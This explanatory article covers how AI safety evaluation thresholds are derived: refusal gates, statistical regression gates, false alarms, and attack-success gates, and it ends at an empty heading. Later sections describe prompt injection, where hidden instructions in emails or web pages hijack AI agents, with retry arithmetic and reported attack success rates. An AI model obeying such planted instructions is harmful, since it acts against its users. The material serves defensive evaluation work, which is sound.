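# Safety thresholds in AI evaluation: how the numbers are derived, documented and revised

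## What a gate threshold is and the four grounds a number can rest on

A safety threshold in AI evaluation is a number, fixed in advance, that a developer compares with a test result before releasing an AI system, updating it or giving more people access to it. Developers of the most capable models began to publish rules for these decisions in late 2023, when Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI the first version of its Preparedness Framework. These documents state beforehand which findings call for stronger safeguards or a halt. By mid-2025 more than a dozen leading firms had one, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Smaller companies that build products on these models also use thresholds,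 often as an automatic check on each new version.

A *gate* is a test result that must meet a stated condition before the system may go ahead. The *gate threshold* is the number in that condition, with its unit and the direction in which the result must meet it. Suppose a company tests its chatbot with 200 prompts that ask for help with fraud, weapons, stalking and self-harm, and will release a new version only if it refuses at least 95% of them. The threshold is 95%, the unit is the share of prompts refused, and the score must be 95% or higher. A new version refuses 192 of the 200 prompts, or 96%, so the company releases it.

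The *validation report* records the tests, thresholds, results and decision for that one version. In *MERCI Cards*, Komarla and Szymanski (2026) designed a form of this report for AI tools used in criminal justice. The team fills in a numbered card for each round of testing, writing down every choice it made and why. Komarla and Szymanski write that setting a release threshold turns a general commitment to quality into "a number somebody has to defend". The card doesn't prescribe threshold values, so the team chooses them.

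### The measurement, the threshold and the decision

In the chatbot example, 96% is the measurement, 95% is the threshold and the release is the decision. People often shorten this to "it passed at 95%", which hides that each part can be wrong while the others are right.

The company counted refusals on 200 particular prompts, but it presumably cares about the prompts that strangers will type next month. *New Report*, the February 2026 announcement of a statistical guide for evaluators from the US standards institute NIST, separates benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider universe of similar questions). NIST compared 22 models on three common benchmarks and noted that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An average can also hide poor performance in one category.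 If the 200 prompts fall into four groups of 50, the chatbot could refuse every prompt in three groups but only 42 of the 50 about weapons, and still score 96%. Komarla and Szymanski therefore require a minimum score on each dimension as well as on the average.

A threshold can be a limit on the true value or on the measured value, and calibration laboratories have separate terms for the two. *Decision Rule Guidance* (2024), a calibration guide that restates the definitions of the laboratory accreditation body ILAC, calls the limit on the permissible true value the tolerance limit and the limit on the permissible measured value the acceptance limit. The gap between them is the guard band. If the company needs the chatbot's true refusal rate on such prompts to be at least 95%, it might require a measured score of 97%, with a guard band of two points. If a validation report gives only "95%",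 the reader can't tell which limit the company meant.

The same score against the same threshold can lead to different actions, depending on the decision rule. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a release gate for a multi-agent marketing assistant. One of its five conditions is a safety pass rate of at least 95%. A build that meets all five conditions is promoted. A build that falls below 70% of any threshold, which for safety means below 66.5%, is sent back immediately, and anything in between is held for an engineer to review. A safety score of 94% would therefore hold the release for review. Over 38 test runs, the gate promoted 36 builds, sent back two, and held none for review.

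### Four grounds for a number

A developer who sets a threshold at 95%, rather than 90% or 99%, can base that number on the system's past performance, a reference score, a rule, or expert opinion.

An *empirical prior* is evidence from earlier runs, pilots or incidents about what values to expect. It shows what normal behaviour looks like, which helps evaluators notice when something has broken, but it gives no reason to think that normal behaviour is good enough. In Maiorano's trial runs, the assistant succeeded on about 92–95% of ordinary tasks, and he set that threshold at 80% to leave room for development. The rate never fell below 91.5% in the study, so a new build could have scored ten points below the worst earlier build and still been released. For citing sources he again chose 80%, below a trial baseline of 88–95%, and this gate stopped the two rejected builds, which both scored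 50%. The other 36 runs all scored 86% or more, so any threshold from 51% to 86% would have stopped the same two builds, although Maiorano takes the result as confirmation that 80% is the right boundary. Priors also become outdated. The set of test questions grew from 59 to 133 and became harder, which moved the baseline away from the one that had justified the thresholds.

A *benchmark floor* comes from a reference result on a test, such as the average of human experts or the score of the previous model. It gives the number a meaning outside the system's own history. For example, a score of 60% is easier to interpret once one knows that specialists average 55%. However, a floor does not link the score to harm in the world. Floors fail when test questions leak into training data and inflate the score. NIST hopes to limit this problem with an evaluation programme whose questions developers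 never see, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported in July 2026. Floors also fail when the baseline drifts. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that developers variously compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own last model and competitors' models. If each release need only be about as safe as the one before, total risk can rise while every comparison looks acceptable. A baseline fixed at one date avoids this, though the Frontier Model Forum objects in its technical report that it could put a careful developer at a disadvantage when others proceed with weaker safeguards.

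With *regulatory alignment*, the developer matches the threshold to a figure or duty in a law, code of practice or standard. This gives the threshold legitimacy, because a public body has decided how much risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues cite US aviation, where failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must not be more probable than one in a billion per flight-hour, and British nuclear regulation, where a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. These figures don't come with a method for converting a chatbot's refusal rate into deaths per year. The typical fault is to claim regulatory authority that the cited source doesn't have. Maiorano calls his 95% safety threshold consistent with "responsible AI deployment standards", but instead of a standard he cites a 2022 research paper on Constitutional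 AI, a method for training models to be harmless.

*Expert judgement* is used where no data or rule exists. It can take in things that a benchmark leaves out, such as who the attacker is likely to be and how bad the harm would be. It cannot create evidence, and a number that began as a suggestion tends to become accepted through repetition. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025) reports how 13 privacy specialists rated statements about artificial datasets that imitate real personal records, over three anonymous rounds with feedback in between. The panel agreed on ten of the eleven statements. The exception proposed a threshold of 0.2 for how well an attacker can tell whether a given person's record was in the original data, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Several earlier authors had used that value,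 but the panellists ended up uncertain about it. They objected that the right value depends on context, that people would adopt a suggested value without adjusting it, and that there was too little evidence for 0.2 in particular. Even specialists who agreed on nearly everything about how to do the measurement could not agree on this number, so a threshold justified only by "expert consultation" deserves some suspicion until the reader knows what the experts based it on.

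One number often rests on several grounds. Maiorano's 95% threshold for safety draws on trial runs, an appeal to standards, and his judgement that a 5% allowance suits borderline queries. He adds that a clinical system would need at least 99%, a figure that reflects the greater harm of a mistake in a clinic rather than any new measurement. Each ground can weaken for different reasons, so if a report gives only the final number, readers can't tell when it is out of date.

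### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Thresholds also differ in what they limit. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes three main types in use.

A *compute threshold* caps the amount of computation used to train a model, or sets an amount above which duties apply. Developers can measure training computation easily, before running any tests. More computation has so far correlated with greater ability, but the brief calls computation an imperfect proxy because better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less of it, and many large models are harmless. The brief recommends using compute at best as a first filter for deciding which models to examine.

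A *risk threshold* states the likelihood and severity of harm that the developer or regulator will accept. This is the quantity people care about, but it is also the hardest to estimate for AI, which lacks aviation's long record of failures and well-understood ways of failing. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives a form such a limit might take, with the numbers left unspecified: the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points.

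A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will require stronger safeguards, for example the ability to give clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen. Most company frameworks use this type. The Forum's brief describes it as a workable compromise because capabilities are more closely tied to harm than compute is, and are easier to measure than risk. However, measuring an ability in the laboratory doesn't account for who will have access to the model or what defences they will meet. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* recommends that companies use the types together: first decide how much risk is tolerable, then derive capability thresholds from that, and base decisions mainly on capabilities.

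A capability threshold is usually stated in words rather than as a number, so evaluators still have to choose a test score to represent it. That score is a gate threshold, and unlike with the chatbot's threshold, the developer wants the model to stay below it. For models that score above it, the Forum's technical report describes a further threshold that determines whether the developer may deploy them once safeguards are in place. A refusal test like the chatbot's belongs at this later stage.

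### Chance, and the two ways to be wrong

Every score depends partly on luck. If the company had written 200 other prompts of the same kind, the chatbot might have refused 189 of them, or 195. The *standard error* measures how much a score typically differs from its long-run value because of this luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide from Anthropic, recommends reporting it beside every result. For 192 refusals out of 200, it is about 1.4 percentage points. A 95% *confidence interval* extends roughly two standard errors to either side of the score, here from 93.3% to 98.7%, and about 95 in 100 intervals built this way would contain the long-run value. The chatbot that passed at 96% may therefore refuse fewer than 95% of such prompts in the long run. Prompts that resemble one another provide less information than the same number of unrelated prompts, which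 widens the interval further. On one reading test that Miller examined, the interval became more than three times as wide.

Luck of this kind can cause two errors. A *false pass* releases a system that the developer should have held, and a *false block* holds a system that was safe to release. Manufacturers call the risks of these errors consumer's risk and producer's risk, and ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2012) treats the choice of acceptance limit as a way to balance them. With 200 unrelated prompts and a threshold of 95%, a chatbot whose true refusal rate is 93% will pass about one time in six, while one whose true rate is 97% will fail about one time in 25. If the threshold is raised to 97%, the weaker chatbot almost never passes, but the better one fails about four times in ten. Using more prompts makes both errors less likely, whereas moving the threshold makes one less likely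 and the other more likely. The right threshold therefore depends on how serious each error is.

The discussion so far treats the ten or so prompts that may slip past the chatbot as a matter of counting, which is right for some gates. For example, a team may want to know whether last night's change made its assistant worse or the score dropped by chance. It can set a *sampling-variance threshold*, which sits just outside the range in which scores move when nothing has changed. Where that threshold falls depends on the number of questions and the spread of past results.

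A gate against misuse must also account for whether someone could exploit the remaining failures. Attackers don't draw prompts at random. They search for ones that work, try again when they fail, and share what they find. Pilgram and colleagues found a similar problem in data privacy when they simulated attackers who matched records on every possible combination of 20 personal attributes. The attack that used all 20, which many researchers had assumed was the worst case, did far less well than the best smaller combination, so testing it alone would have made the data look safer than they were. An *exploitability-driven threshold* therefore starts from the damage an adversary could do with the remaining failures and works back to the *attack success rate* (the share of attempts that get through) that the developer can accept. Testing a thousand more prompts would give the company a much more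 precise estimate of how often its chatbot fails, but it wouldn't show whether a 5% failure rate is tolerable when the subject is weapons.

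## Thresholds set by sampling noise: a regression gate for software releases

Companies often change their AI systems by switching to a cheaper model, rewording the instructions or adding documents to the collection that the system searches. After each change, they need to check for a *regression*, meaning that the system has got worse. A sampling-variance threshold is the largest drop in the test score that they will attribute to chance.

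*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for this decision. Consultants use it to assess retrieval-augmented generation systems, in which a language model looks up passages in a client's documents and answers from them. The gate compares the old and new versions on the same test questions, usually a few dozen to a few hundred, and then promotes the new version, sends it to a person for review, or blocks it. If evidence is missing, the result is "not evaluable", so a test that failed to run can't count as a pass.

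### The probability of regression

A pass rate of 90% on 200 questions is compatible with a range of long-run rates. AGO starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. After 180 passes in 200, most of the updated distribution, called the *posterior*, lies between about 85% and 93%. AGO computes a posterior for each category of question and combines the categories by weight. It then draws random pairs of values, one for each version. The posterior probability of regression is the share of pairs in which the new version is more than three percentage points below the old one. The three-point margin represents the smallest drop that matters in practice, and the consultants can change it for each client.

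A probability of 0.80 or more blocks the release. The threshold for human review is 0.50 in the "balanced" profile and 0.40 in the stricter "decision-grade" profile. A release below the review threshold goes through.

With 200 questions per version and a pass rate in the high eighties, a probability of 0.40 corresponds to an observed drop of about 2 percentage points, 0.50 to about 3 and 0.80 to about 6. The balanced profile therefore releases almost the same versions as a naive rule that releases any version whose pass rate has fallen by no more than 3 points.

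Zeloni and colleagues tested the gate on simulated results. They gave the old version true pass rates of 90%, 85% and 80% in three categories, and made the new version five points worse, equally good or five points better in all of them. For each case they generated 1,000 pairs of test runs at five sizes, from 20 to 200 questions. With 200 questions, the decision-grade profile gave these results:

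| True change | Average probability of regression | Promoted | Reviewed | Blocked | Promoted by the naive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 points | 0.638 | 22.2% | 41.6% | 36.2% | 29.3% |
| None | 0.249 | 76.2% | 21.1% | 2.7% | 82.1% |
| +5 points | 0.028 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 99.8% |

A team sees only one result per release, and single results scatter widely, although the averages are far apart. Even the strict profile promoted more than a fifth of the versions that were five points worse. It also raised a false alarm on 23.8% of the versions that hadn't changed.

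For the balanced profile, Zeloni and colleagues give only ranges across the five test sizes. This profile promoted 29.8–43.9% of the worse versions, which is no better than the naive rule's 29.3–41.8%, as expected from the conversion into points. The decision-grade profile promoted fewer of them, 22.2–35.1%, but its false-alarm rate was 23.8–48.6%, against 17.0–39.4% for the balanced profile. The balanced profile promoted 77.4–99.8% of the improved versions and the decision-grade profile 71.5–99.4%. The choice between 0.40 and 0.50 therefore depends on how many needless reviews are acceptable for each bad release avoided, and so on how serious each error is. The choice is also imprecise, because the simulation used only 121 random draws per posterior. Near the review thresholds, the estimated probability was typically off by about 0.04, almost half the distance between the two profiles.

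### From the standard error to a threshold

A team can derive a simpler threshold by hand. Suppose a system passes 90% of 200 test questions.

The standard error of a pass rate is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the rate and n is the number of questions. Here that is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1/200, or 2.1 percentage points. The new version's score has a similar standard error. If the two runs are independent, the variances of their scores (the squares of the standard errors) add, so the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 3.0 points.

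When nothing has changed, the observed difference falls more than 1.645 standard errors below zero about 5% of the time. With a standard error of 3.0 points, that is a drop of more than 4.9 points. A team willing to wrongly block one unchanged release in 20 would therefore block any version that scores at least about five points lower than its predecessor.

The gate catches only about half of real five-point drops. If the true pass rate falls from 90% to 85%, the observed drops will centre on five points, so roughly half will be too small to fail the gate. The chance of catching a real drop of a given size is the test's *power*. For a power of 80% against this drop, the usual formula for comparing two proportions requires about 540 questions per version. With that many questions, the threshold falls to about 3.0 points.

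The threshold is thus different from the drop that the gate can reliably detect. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of claimed improvements in answering questions about videos, makes the same distinction. Its minimum detectable effect is the change that a test would detect 80% of the time, though the test may also detect smaller changes. If a validation report contains only the phrase "5-point regression gate", readers can't tell whether 5 points is the threshold or the reliably detectable drop.

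### Comparing answers question by question

The calculation so far treats the two runs as independent, but both versions usually answer the same questions. A hard question lowers both scores, and this shared effect cancels out in the difference between them. *McNemar's test* (1947) accounts for this by counting only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong.

Suppose the versions disagree on 20 of the 200 questions. The new one fails 15 that the old one passed and passes five that the old one failed, so its score drops by five points. If neither version were better, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the new one would do worse on 15 or more of the 20 about 2% of the time. The independent calculation gave a probability of about 5% for the same drop. If the new version had failed ten questions that the old one passed and fixed none, the score would also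 have dropped by five points, but the probability would have been one in 1,024.

If there is no real change, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the disagreement rate divided by the number of questions. With 10% disagreement and 200 questions, the standard error is 2.2 points instead of 3.0, and the threshold falls from 4.9 points to 3.7. A team would need about 245 questions to catch four in five true five-point drops, less than half the earlier 540.

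Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, applied this test at Amazon to models that engineers had compressed to make them cheaper to run. They calculate that treating the two runs as independent overstates the noise by a factor of about 2.2 in a typical case. They also reran an unchanged model on 25,282 questions with settings that should have produced identical answers. Rounding errors still switched 1.3% of the answers between right and wrong, and up to 2.8% when the hardware or serving software changed. The test flagged none of these reruns, but it did flag a compressed model that had lost 0.79 points, a drop with a probability of about two in 100,000 if nothing had changed. A rule that tolerates any drop of up to two points would have passed that model.

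Kübler and colleagues conclude that a fixed accuracy threshold can't be robust across models and datasets, because the noise depends on how often the versions disagree. This is a good argument about thresholds meant to detect change, but it doesn't apply to a limit on how much harm a system may do, which shouldn't move when the measurement gets noisier.

They also recommend removing questions whose results never change. On one benchmark of 12,032 questions, 5,604 gave the same result in all ten trial runs, so running them added cost without helping to tell versions apart. The shortened test can no longer be used to report the system's overall accuracy.

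AGO does not yet use a paired comparison. It models the runs as independent even when they share questions, which overstates the noise and pulls the probability of regression towards 0.50 from both sides. A version with a small observed drop may cross 0.40 and go to review unnecessarily, while a version with a large drop may fall below 0.80 and get a review instead of a block. Zeloni and colleagues call the independence assumption conservative because it pushes the gate towards review and blocking, but they are right only about review. The simulation can't show how often these errors occur because it generated the old and new results independently.

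### Repeated runs and noisy graders

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same version can get different scores on the same questions. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) shows this in a system that ranks possible diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. The researchers removed one component at a time and retested the system on 624 cases. The removed components all ran after the ranking step and could not have affected it, but the share of cases with the right diagnosis in first place still moved by up to 2.4 points. That change could easily have been mistaken for evidence that one of the components hurt performance.

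Averaging several runs reduces this noise, though slowly. For AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found a median standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. With that much noise, detecting a two-point improvement with 80% power takes about nine runs of each version, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. These figures come from ten runs of each of six configurations on 500 programming tasks, according to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a later study of coding agents that uses the same approach. Runs of the same agent began to diverge within the first few percent of the text they produced.

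Repeated runs don't help if the questions are unrepresentative: running 200 easy questions 36 times gives a very precise score on easy questions.

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, measured how repeated runs affect scores on a Norwegian safety test with eight scenarios. One model plays the user, the model under test responds, and a third model grades the conversation. For models with their safety training intact, the score from a single run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the score from nine runs by only 0.9 points. The nine-run figure understates the error because those nine runs were among the ten used to calculate the average. The single-run figure is a strong reason not to set a five-point threshold on one run of a small test.

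The grader also adds noise. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) tests agents that use software tools with images. When the researchers repeated the whole test three times, the success rates of two models had standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points. When they repeated only the grading, on the same conversations, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79 points. Three repetitions give a rough estimate at best, but much of the variation evidently came from the grader. Numerical ratings can be even noisier. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that 44.7% of the variance in two AI judges' scores came from the judges' inconsistency when they rated the same answer again.

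A team needs to measure how often a safety judge's verdicts change on a plain rerun before attributing changed verdicts to anything else. For a judge that reverses 5% of its verdicts on a plain rerun, *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) calculates that detecting a further five percentage points of reversals takes about 185 items, and detecting a further three points takes 477.

Repeating a test cannot correct a grader that is consistently wrong. Zeloni and colleagues compared two AI judges with reference labels on whether 1,200 answers were faithful to their source documents. They measured how often each judge ranked a faithful answer above an unfaithful one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The cheaper judge scored 0.603, although its output was always well formed and its explanations plausible. The better judge scored 0.783 overall, but only 0.62 on legal contracts.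 AGO therefore requires a fresh check for each client, with at least 100 cases labelled by two people, before an AI judge's scores may block a release. A team can also use these labels to correct the pass rate for the judge's errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that the limited number of human-labelled cases then becomes the main source of uncertainty, since the judge can grade as many other answers as the team likes.

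### Many gates at once

A team rarely checks just one number. If it runs 20 independent gates, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm on an unchanged system is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Gates that measure related things tend to go off together, which lowers this figure, but engineers will still learn to ignore alarms that are usually false.

The simplest correction divides the 5% among the gates, leaving each with 0.25%. In the earlier example with 200 questions and independent runs, this raises the threshold from 4.9 points to 8.4. If one of the 20 measures truly drops by five points, its gate catches the drop only about 15% of the time.

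Kübler and colleagues offer three less blunt methods. The first pools all questions into one large test, which works best when a change does a little damage on every benchmark. The second takes the worst result and calculates how often chance alone would produce one as bad, which suits damage confined to a single benchmark. The third, Fisher's method, combines the probabilities from the separate tests and falls between the other two. Kübler and colleagues flag a version if any of the three methods does, which can at most triple the false-alarm rate.

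A team can also measure its false alarms directly with an *A/A test*, which compares a system with itself. In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, Ren and Ahn (2026) did this for a business-analysis assistant with 1,136 users. They split the users at random into two halves 4,000 times and compared the halves on seven measures, such as the rate of failed answers. A standard test that treated every exchange as independent raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits. Seven independent measures would have produced only about 28%. Most of the false alarms arose because exchanges with the same user resemble one another and a few heavy users can shift a whole rate. Ren and Ahn switched to a test that allows for this and set each threshold from half of the splits. On the other half, at least one of the seven gates raised a false alarm in 4.5% of the splits.

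They then planted defects in the logs to see what the quieter gate could still detect. It detected a 3.2-point rise in failed answers 80% of the time. Only 3.6% of answers failed originally, so failures would have to almost double to be detected at that rate. For users having to repeat a request, the rise had to reach 18.1 points to be detected as often.

### Three other ways to allow for noise

Some gates combine a noise-based threshold with a fixed minimum. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, tested whether image generators that train on their own ratings of their pictures get worse on an outside benchmark. Before looking at the results, they decided to count a drop as real only if it exceeded the larger of 0.04 (four points) and two standard errors. Two standard errors came to 2.7 points, so the threshold was four points, and the observed drops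 of 7.6 and 9.4 points exceeded it. Their standard error covers only the original model's score. Including an equal error for the retrained model would have raised the 2.7 points to 3.8, still below the minimum. This kind of threshold stops a very large test from flagging trivial changes, but it still rises without limit as the test gets smaller.

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) shows that a gate can reject correct changes when its tolerance ignores noise. Akhtyamov simulated a credit-screening system that proposes changes to its own rules after a regulation changes. The gate accepts a change only if it reduces errors by more than chance would explain and no more than 0.5% of previously correct cases become wrong. He also made the system get a random 2% of cases wrong, to imitate ordinary mistakes. A change that alters many decisions is exposed to more of these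 errors, even when it is correct. In the hardest setting, the gate rejected exactly the right change 24 times, and the system recovered in only five of ten trials. With a tolerance of 1%, it recovered in all ten.

Akhtyamov proposes scaling the tolerance to the number of accidents expected from the cases a change affects, but he hasn't tested this yet. The experiment also doesn't show that 1% is safe, because neither setting let a harmful change through.

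In the third example, the false-alarm rate depends on the size of the test, without anyone choosing it. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, audited software that monitors a computer network for intruders. Some detectors score all activity during a quiet period and later raise an alarm at anything above the highest of those scores. If the quiet period contains N scores and later harmless activity is of the same kind, a new harmless score is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking, so it ranks first and sets off an alarm with probability 1/(N + 1). The rate is one in 1,000 with 999 scores and one in 100 with 99. When Moon and colleagues kept only a sample of one detector's quiet-day scores, the median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464, although the detector hadn't changed.

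### What the noise can't decide

A regression gate built on the standard error becomes more permissive as the sample shrinks, whereas the intrusion detector produces more alarms. With 200 questions, the 5% rule holds back a version whose score drops by 4.9 points. With 50 questions the drop must reach 9.9 points, and with 20 questions almost 16. A team under time pressure can therefore make its gate easier to pass by testing on fewer questions.

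Splitting a test into categories has the same effect. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has only about 26 questions per language. The smallest difference it could reliably detect in one language ranges from 12 to 34 points, depending on how often the two systems disagree, so *PolyRoute* does not rank systems by language. A release gate still has to pass or fail each release, and "no significant regression" usually counts as a pass.

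AGO handles small samples better than the 5% rule. With 20 questions, its decision-grade profile sends almost any observed drop to a person, which keeps some uncertain versions from being promoted automatically. But the gate also held back almost half of the unchanged versions, and it still promoted 33% of the versions that were five points worse.

Large samples create the opposite problem, because a test can detect drops too small to matter. Kübler and colleagues could flag a drop of 0.3 points on about 20,000 questions, but their test doesn't measure whether users would notice. *AgentAssay* (2026), a testing method for AI agents, fails a version only if the drop is both statistically significant and at least as large as a minimum set in advance. This filters out trivial drops, but a serious drop can still pass in a small test because it may not be statistically significant.

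A *non-inferiority test* deals with both problems because the new version passes only if the data rule out a drop larger than a stated margin. If the margin is five points and the new version scores the same as the old one, a test with 200 questions rules out a drop of more than 4.9 points, so the new version just passes. A test with 50 questions rules out only drops of more than 9.9 points, so the version fails, and testing less now makes the gate harder to pass. Chen and Pan use such a test to check that a cheaper training method is no worse than a more expensive one, although they never let the margin fall below two standard errors, so noise can still widen the margin.

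Someone still has to choose the margin, because the standard error doesn't determine it. The drifting baseline is also a problem here, because a system that loses one point per release will usually pass a 4.9-point gate each time and be ten points worse after ten releases. A fixed floor can also miss a decline. In Maiorano's marketing assistant, task success fell over the 38 runs by more than chance would explain but never came near the 80% floor.

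Some failures are too serious to average into a score. One answer that leaks a customer's personal data lowers the score on 200 questions by half a point, which is well within the noise. AGO therefore keeps a fixed list of critical failures, including leaks of personal data or passwords, and any one of them blocks the release, regardless of the probability of regression.

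## Thresholds set by what an attacker can do: gates on attack success

An average failure rate can serve a regression gate, but it understates the risk from attackers, who choose their inputs and retry.

In a common attack called *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in an email or web page, and an AI agent that reads the page follows them as if its user had given them. The security company Gray Swan built a benchmark of such attacks with the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeds 7.1% of the time against Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October 2026. The rate is 0.2% when the agent writes code, 4.0% when it uses software tools, and 24.4% when it operates a computer through the screen. An attacker who can choose will target agents that operate a computer through the screen,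 so a company that uses such agents should base its plans on the 24.4% rate.

### The effect of retries

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* calls a 1% attack success rate "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem". One reason is that attackers can retry. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At 1% per attempt, that is 9.6% for 10 attempts and 63% for 100.

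A developer can run this calculation backwards to get a threshold. The developer decides how many attempts an attacker could make (k) and what chance of at least one success is acceptable (r). The success rate per attempt must then be no higher than 1 − (1 − r)^(1/k), which is close to r/k when r is small. To keep the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts under 5%, the rate must be at most 0.051%, or about one success in 1,950 attempts.

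| Attempts the attacker can make | Chance of a success at 1% per attempt | Highest rate that keeps the chance to 5% | Clean test attempts needed to show that rate (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 59 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.51% | 584 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.051% | 5,840 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 0.0051% | 58,400 |

### What a clean test can show

The *zero-failure rule* determines how many attacks a developer must run without a success. If attacks succeed at a true rate of p, the probability that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this probability 5%, which is about 3/n. If a chatbot refuses all 200 prompts in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. To lower the bound to 0.051%, the developer needs about 5,840 attempts without a success.

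The same rule applies to accidents. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of agent safety, recommend that release gates for high-risk uses cover catastrophic outcomes as well as ordinary task success. To show that catastrophic events occur in fewer than 0.1% of runs, a developer needs about 3,000 trials if none of them ends in catastrophe, about 4,740 if one does, and about 6,300 if two do. The developer has to set the permitted number of failures before testing, because extending the test after each failure gives an unsafe agent extra chances to pass.

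This kind of gate also blocks many safe systems. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the cap, gets through 3,000 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. An agent with a rate of 0.01% does so 74% of the time. To pass 19 times in 20, an agent would need a failure rate nearly 60 times lower than the cap. A larger test that permits a few failures blocks fewer safe agents, but the developer must pay for the extra runs.

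### Where the formula fails

Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks from Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time in one attempt, 33.6% in ten and 63% in 100. The formula, applied to the 4.7% rate, predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer succeeded 17.8% of the time in one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, when the formula predicts near certainty. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the rate at 200 attempts to 57.1%.

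The curve flattens because some tasks are much harder to attack than others. Suppose one task in ten is vulnerable, with a 10% chance of success per attempt, and the other nine are immune, so the average success rate is 1%. An attacker who makes 100 attempts at one randomly assigned task succeeds about 10% of the time, while the formula gives 63%. An attacker who knows which tasks are vulnerable succeeds within ten attempts 65% of the time, while the formula gives 9.6%. The average rate therefore overstates the risk from an attacker who can't choose the task and understates the risk from one who can.

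For the same reason, a developer can't work out the risk from repeated attempts if it knows only the average success rate. In a browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and measured the success rate over all attempts. With improved safeguards, the rate for Opus 4.5 was 1.4%, or an average of 1.4 successes per environment. All the successes could have come from a single environment, or the attacker could have broken into every one. To set a gate, a developer needs to know the share of environments broken within the attacker's budget.

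Attackers also learn from failure, which can make later attempts more likely to succeed than earlier ones. The formula can then underestimate an attacker's chance of success even against a single target. Tests often miss this because they replay a fixed set of attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives attack success rates on Gray Swan's benchmark of 0.1% for one attempt, 0.7% for ten and 1.0% for 15. These rates come from five successes in 7,124 runs, and applying the formula to that result gives almost exactly the published figures for ten and 15 attempts. But people wrote the benchmark's attacks against other models, and Gray Swan selected them because they worked on several, so a failed attack in the test can't improve the next one.

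Models that took part in Gray Swan's attack competitions usually do worse on the benchmark, because competitors tailored their attacks to those models. Anthropic leaves these models out of its comparison, which makes the comparison fairer but means the published rates describe attacks by people who haven't yet studied the model. The card warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

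The measured attack success rate can change even if the model doesn't. In July 2026, attacks on Claude Opus 5 had a success rate of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The September system card lists 0.4% and 4.8% for the same model. By then the published results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the test conditions had changed. A gate that allowed 3% within 15 attempts would have passed Opus 5 in July and failed it in September. A developer who sets such a threshold must therefore specify which version of the attack set it applies to.

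Adaptive testing is a better guide. In one such test, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models and ran it 200 times in each of 54 scenarios. Anthropic reports that the attacker succeeded in 58% of attempts against Haiku 4.5 on coding tasks and 19% on computer use, but in fewer than one in 1,000 against Haiku 5.5. This is a large improvement, though an attacker trained on Haiku 5.5 might do better. Even at a rate just under one in 1,000, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would have about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once.

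### Forecasting failures too rare to see

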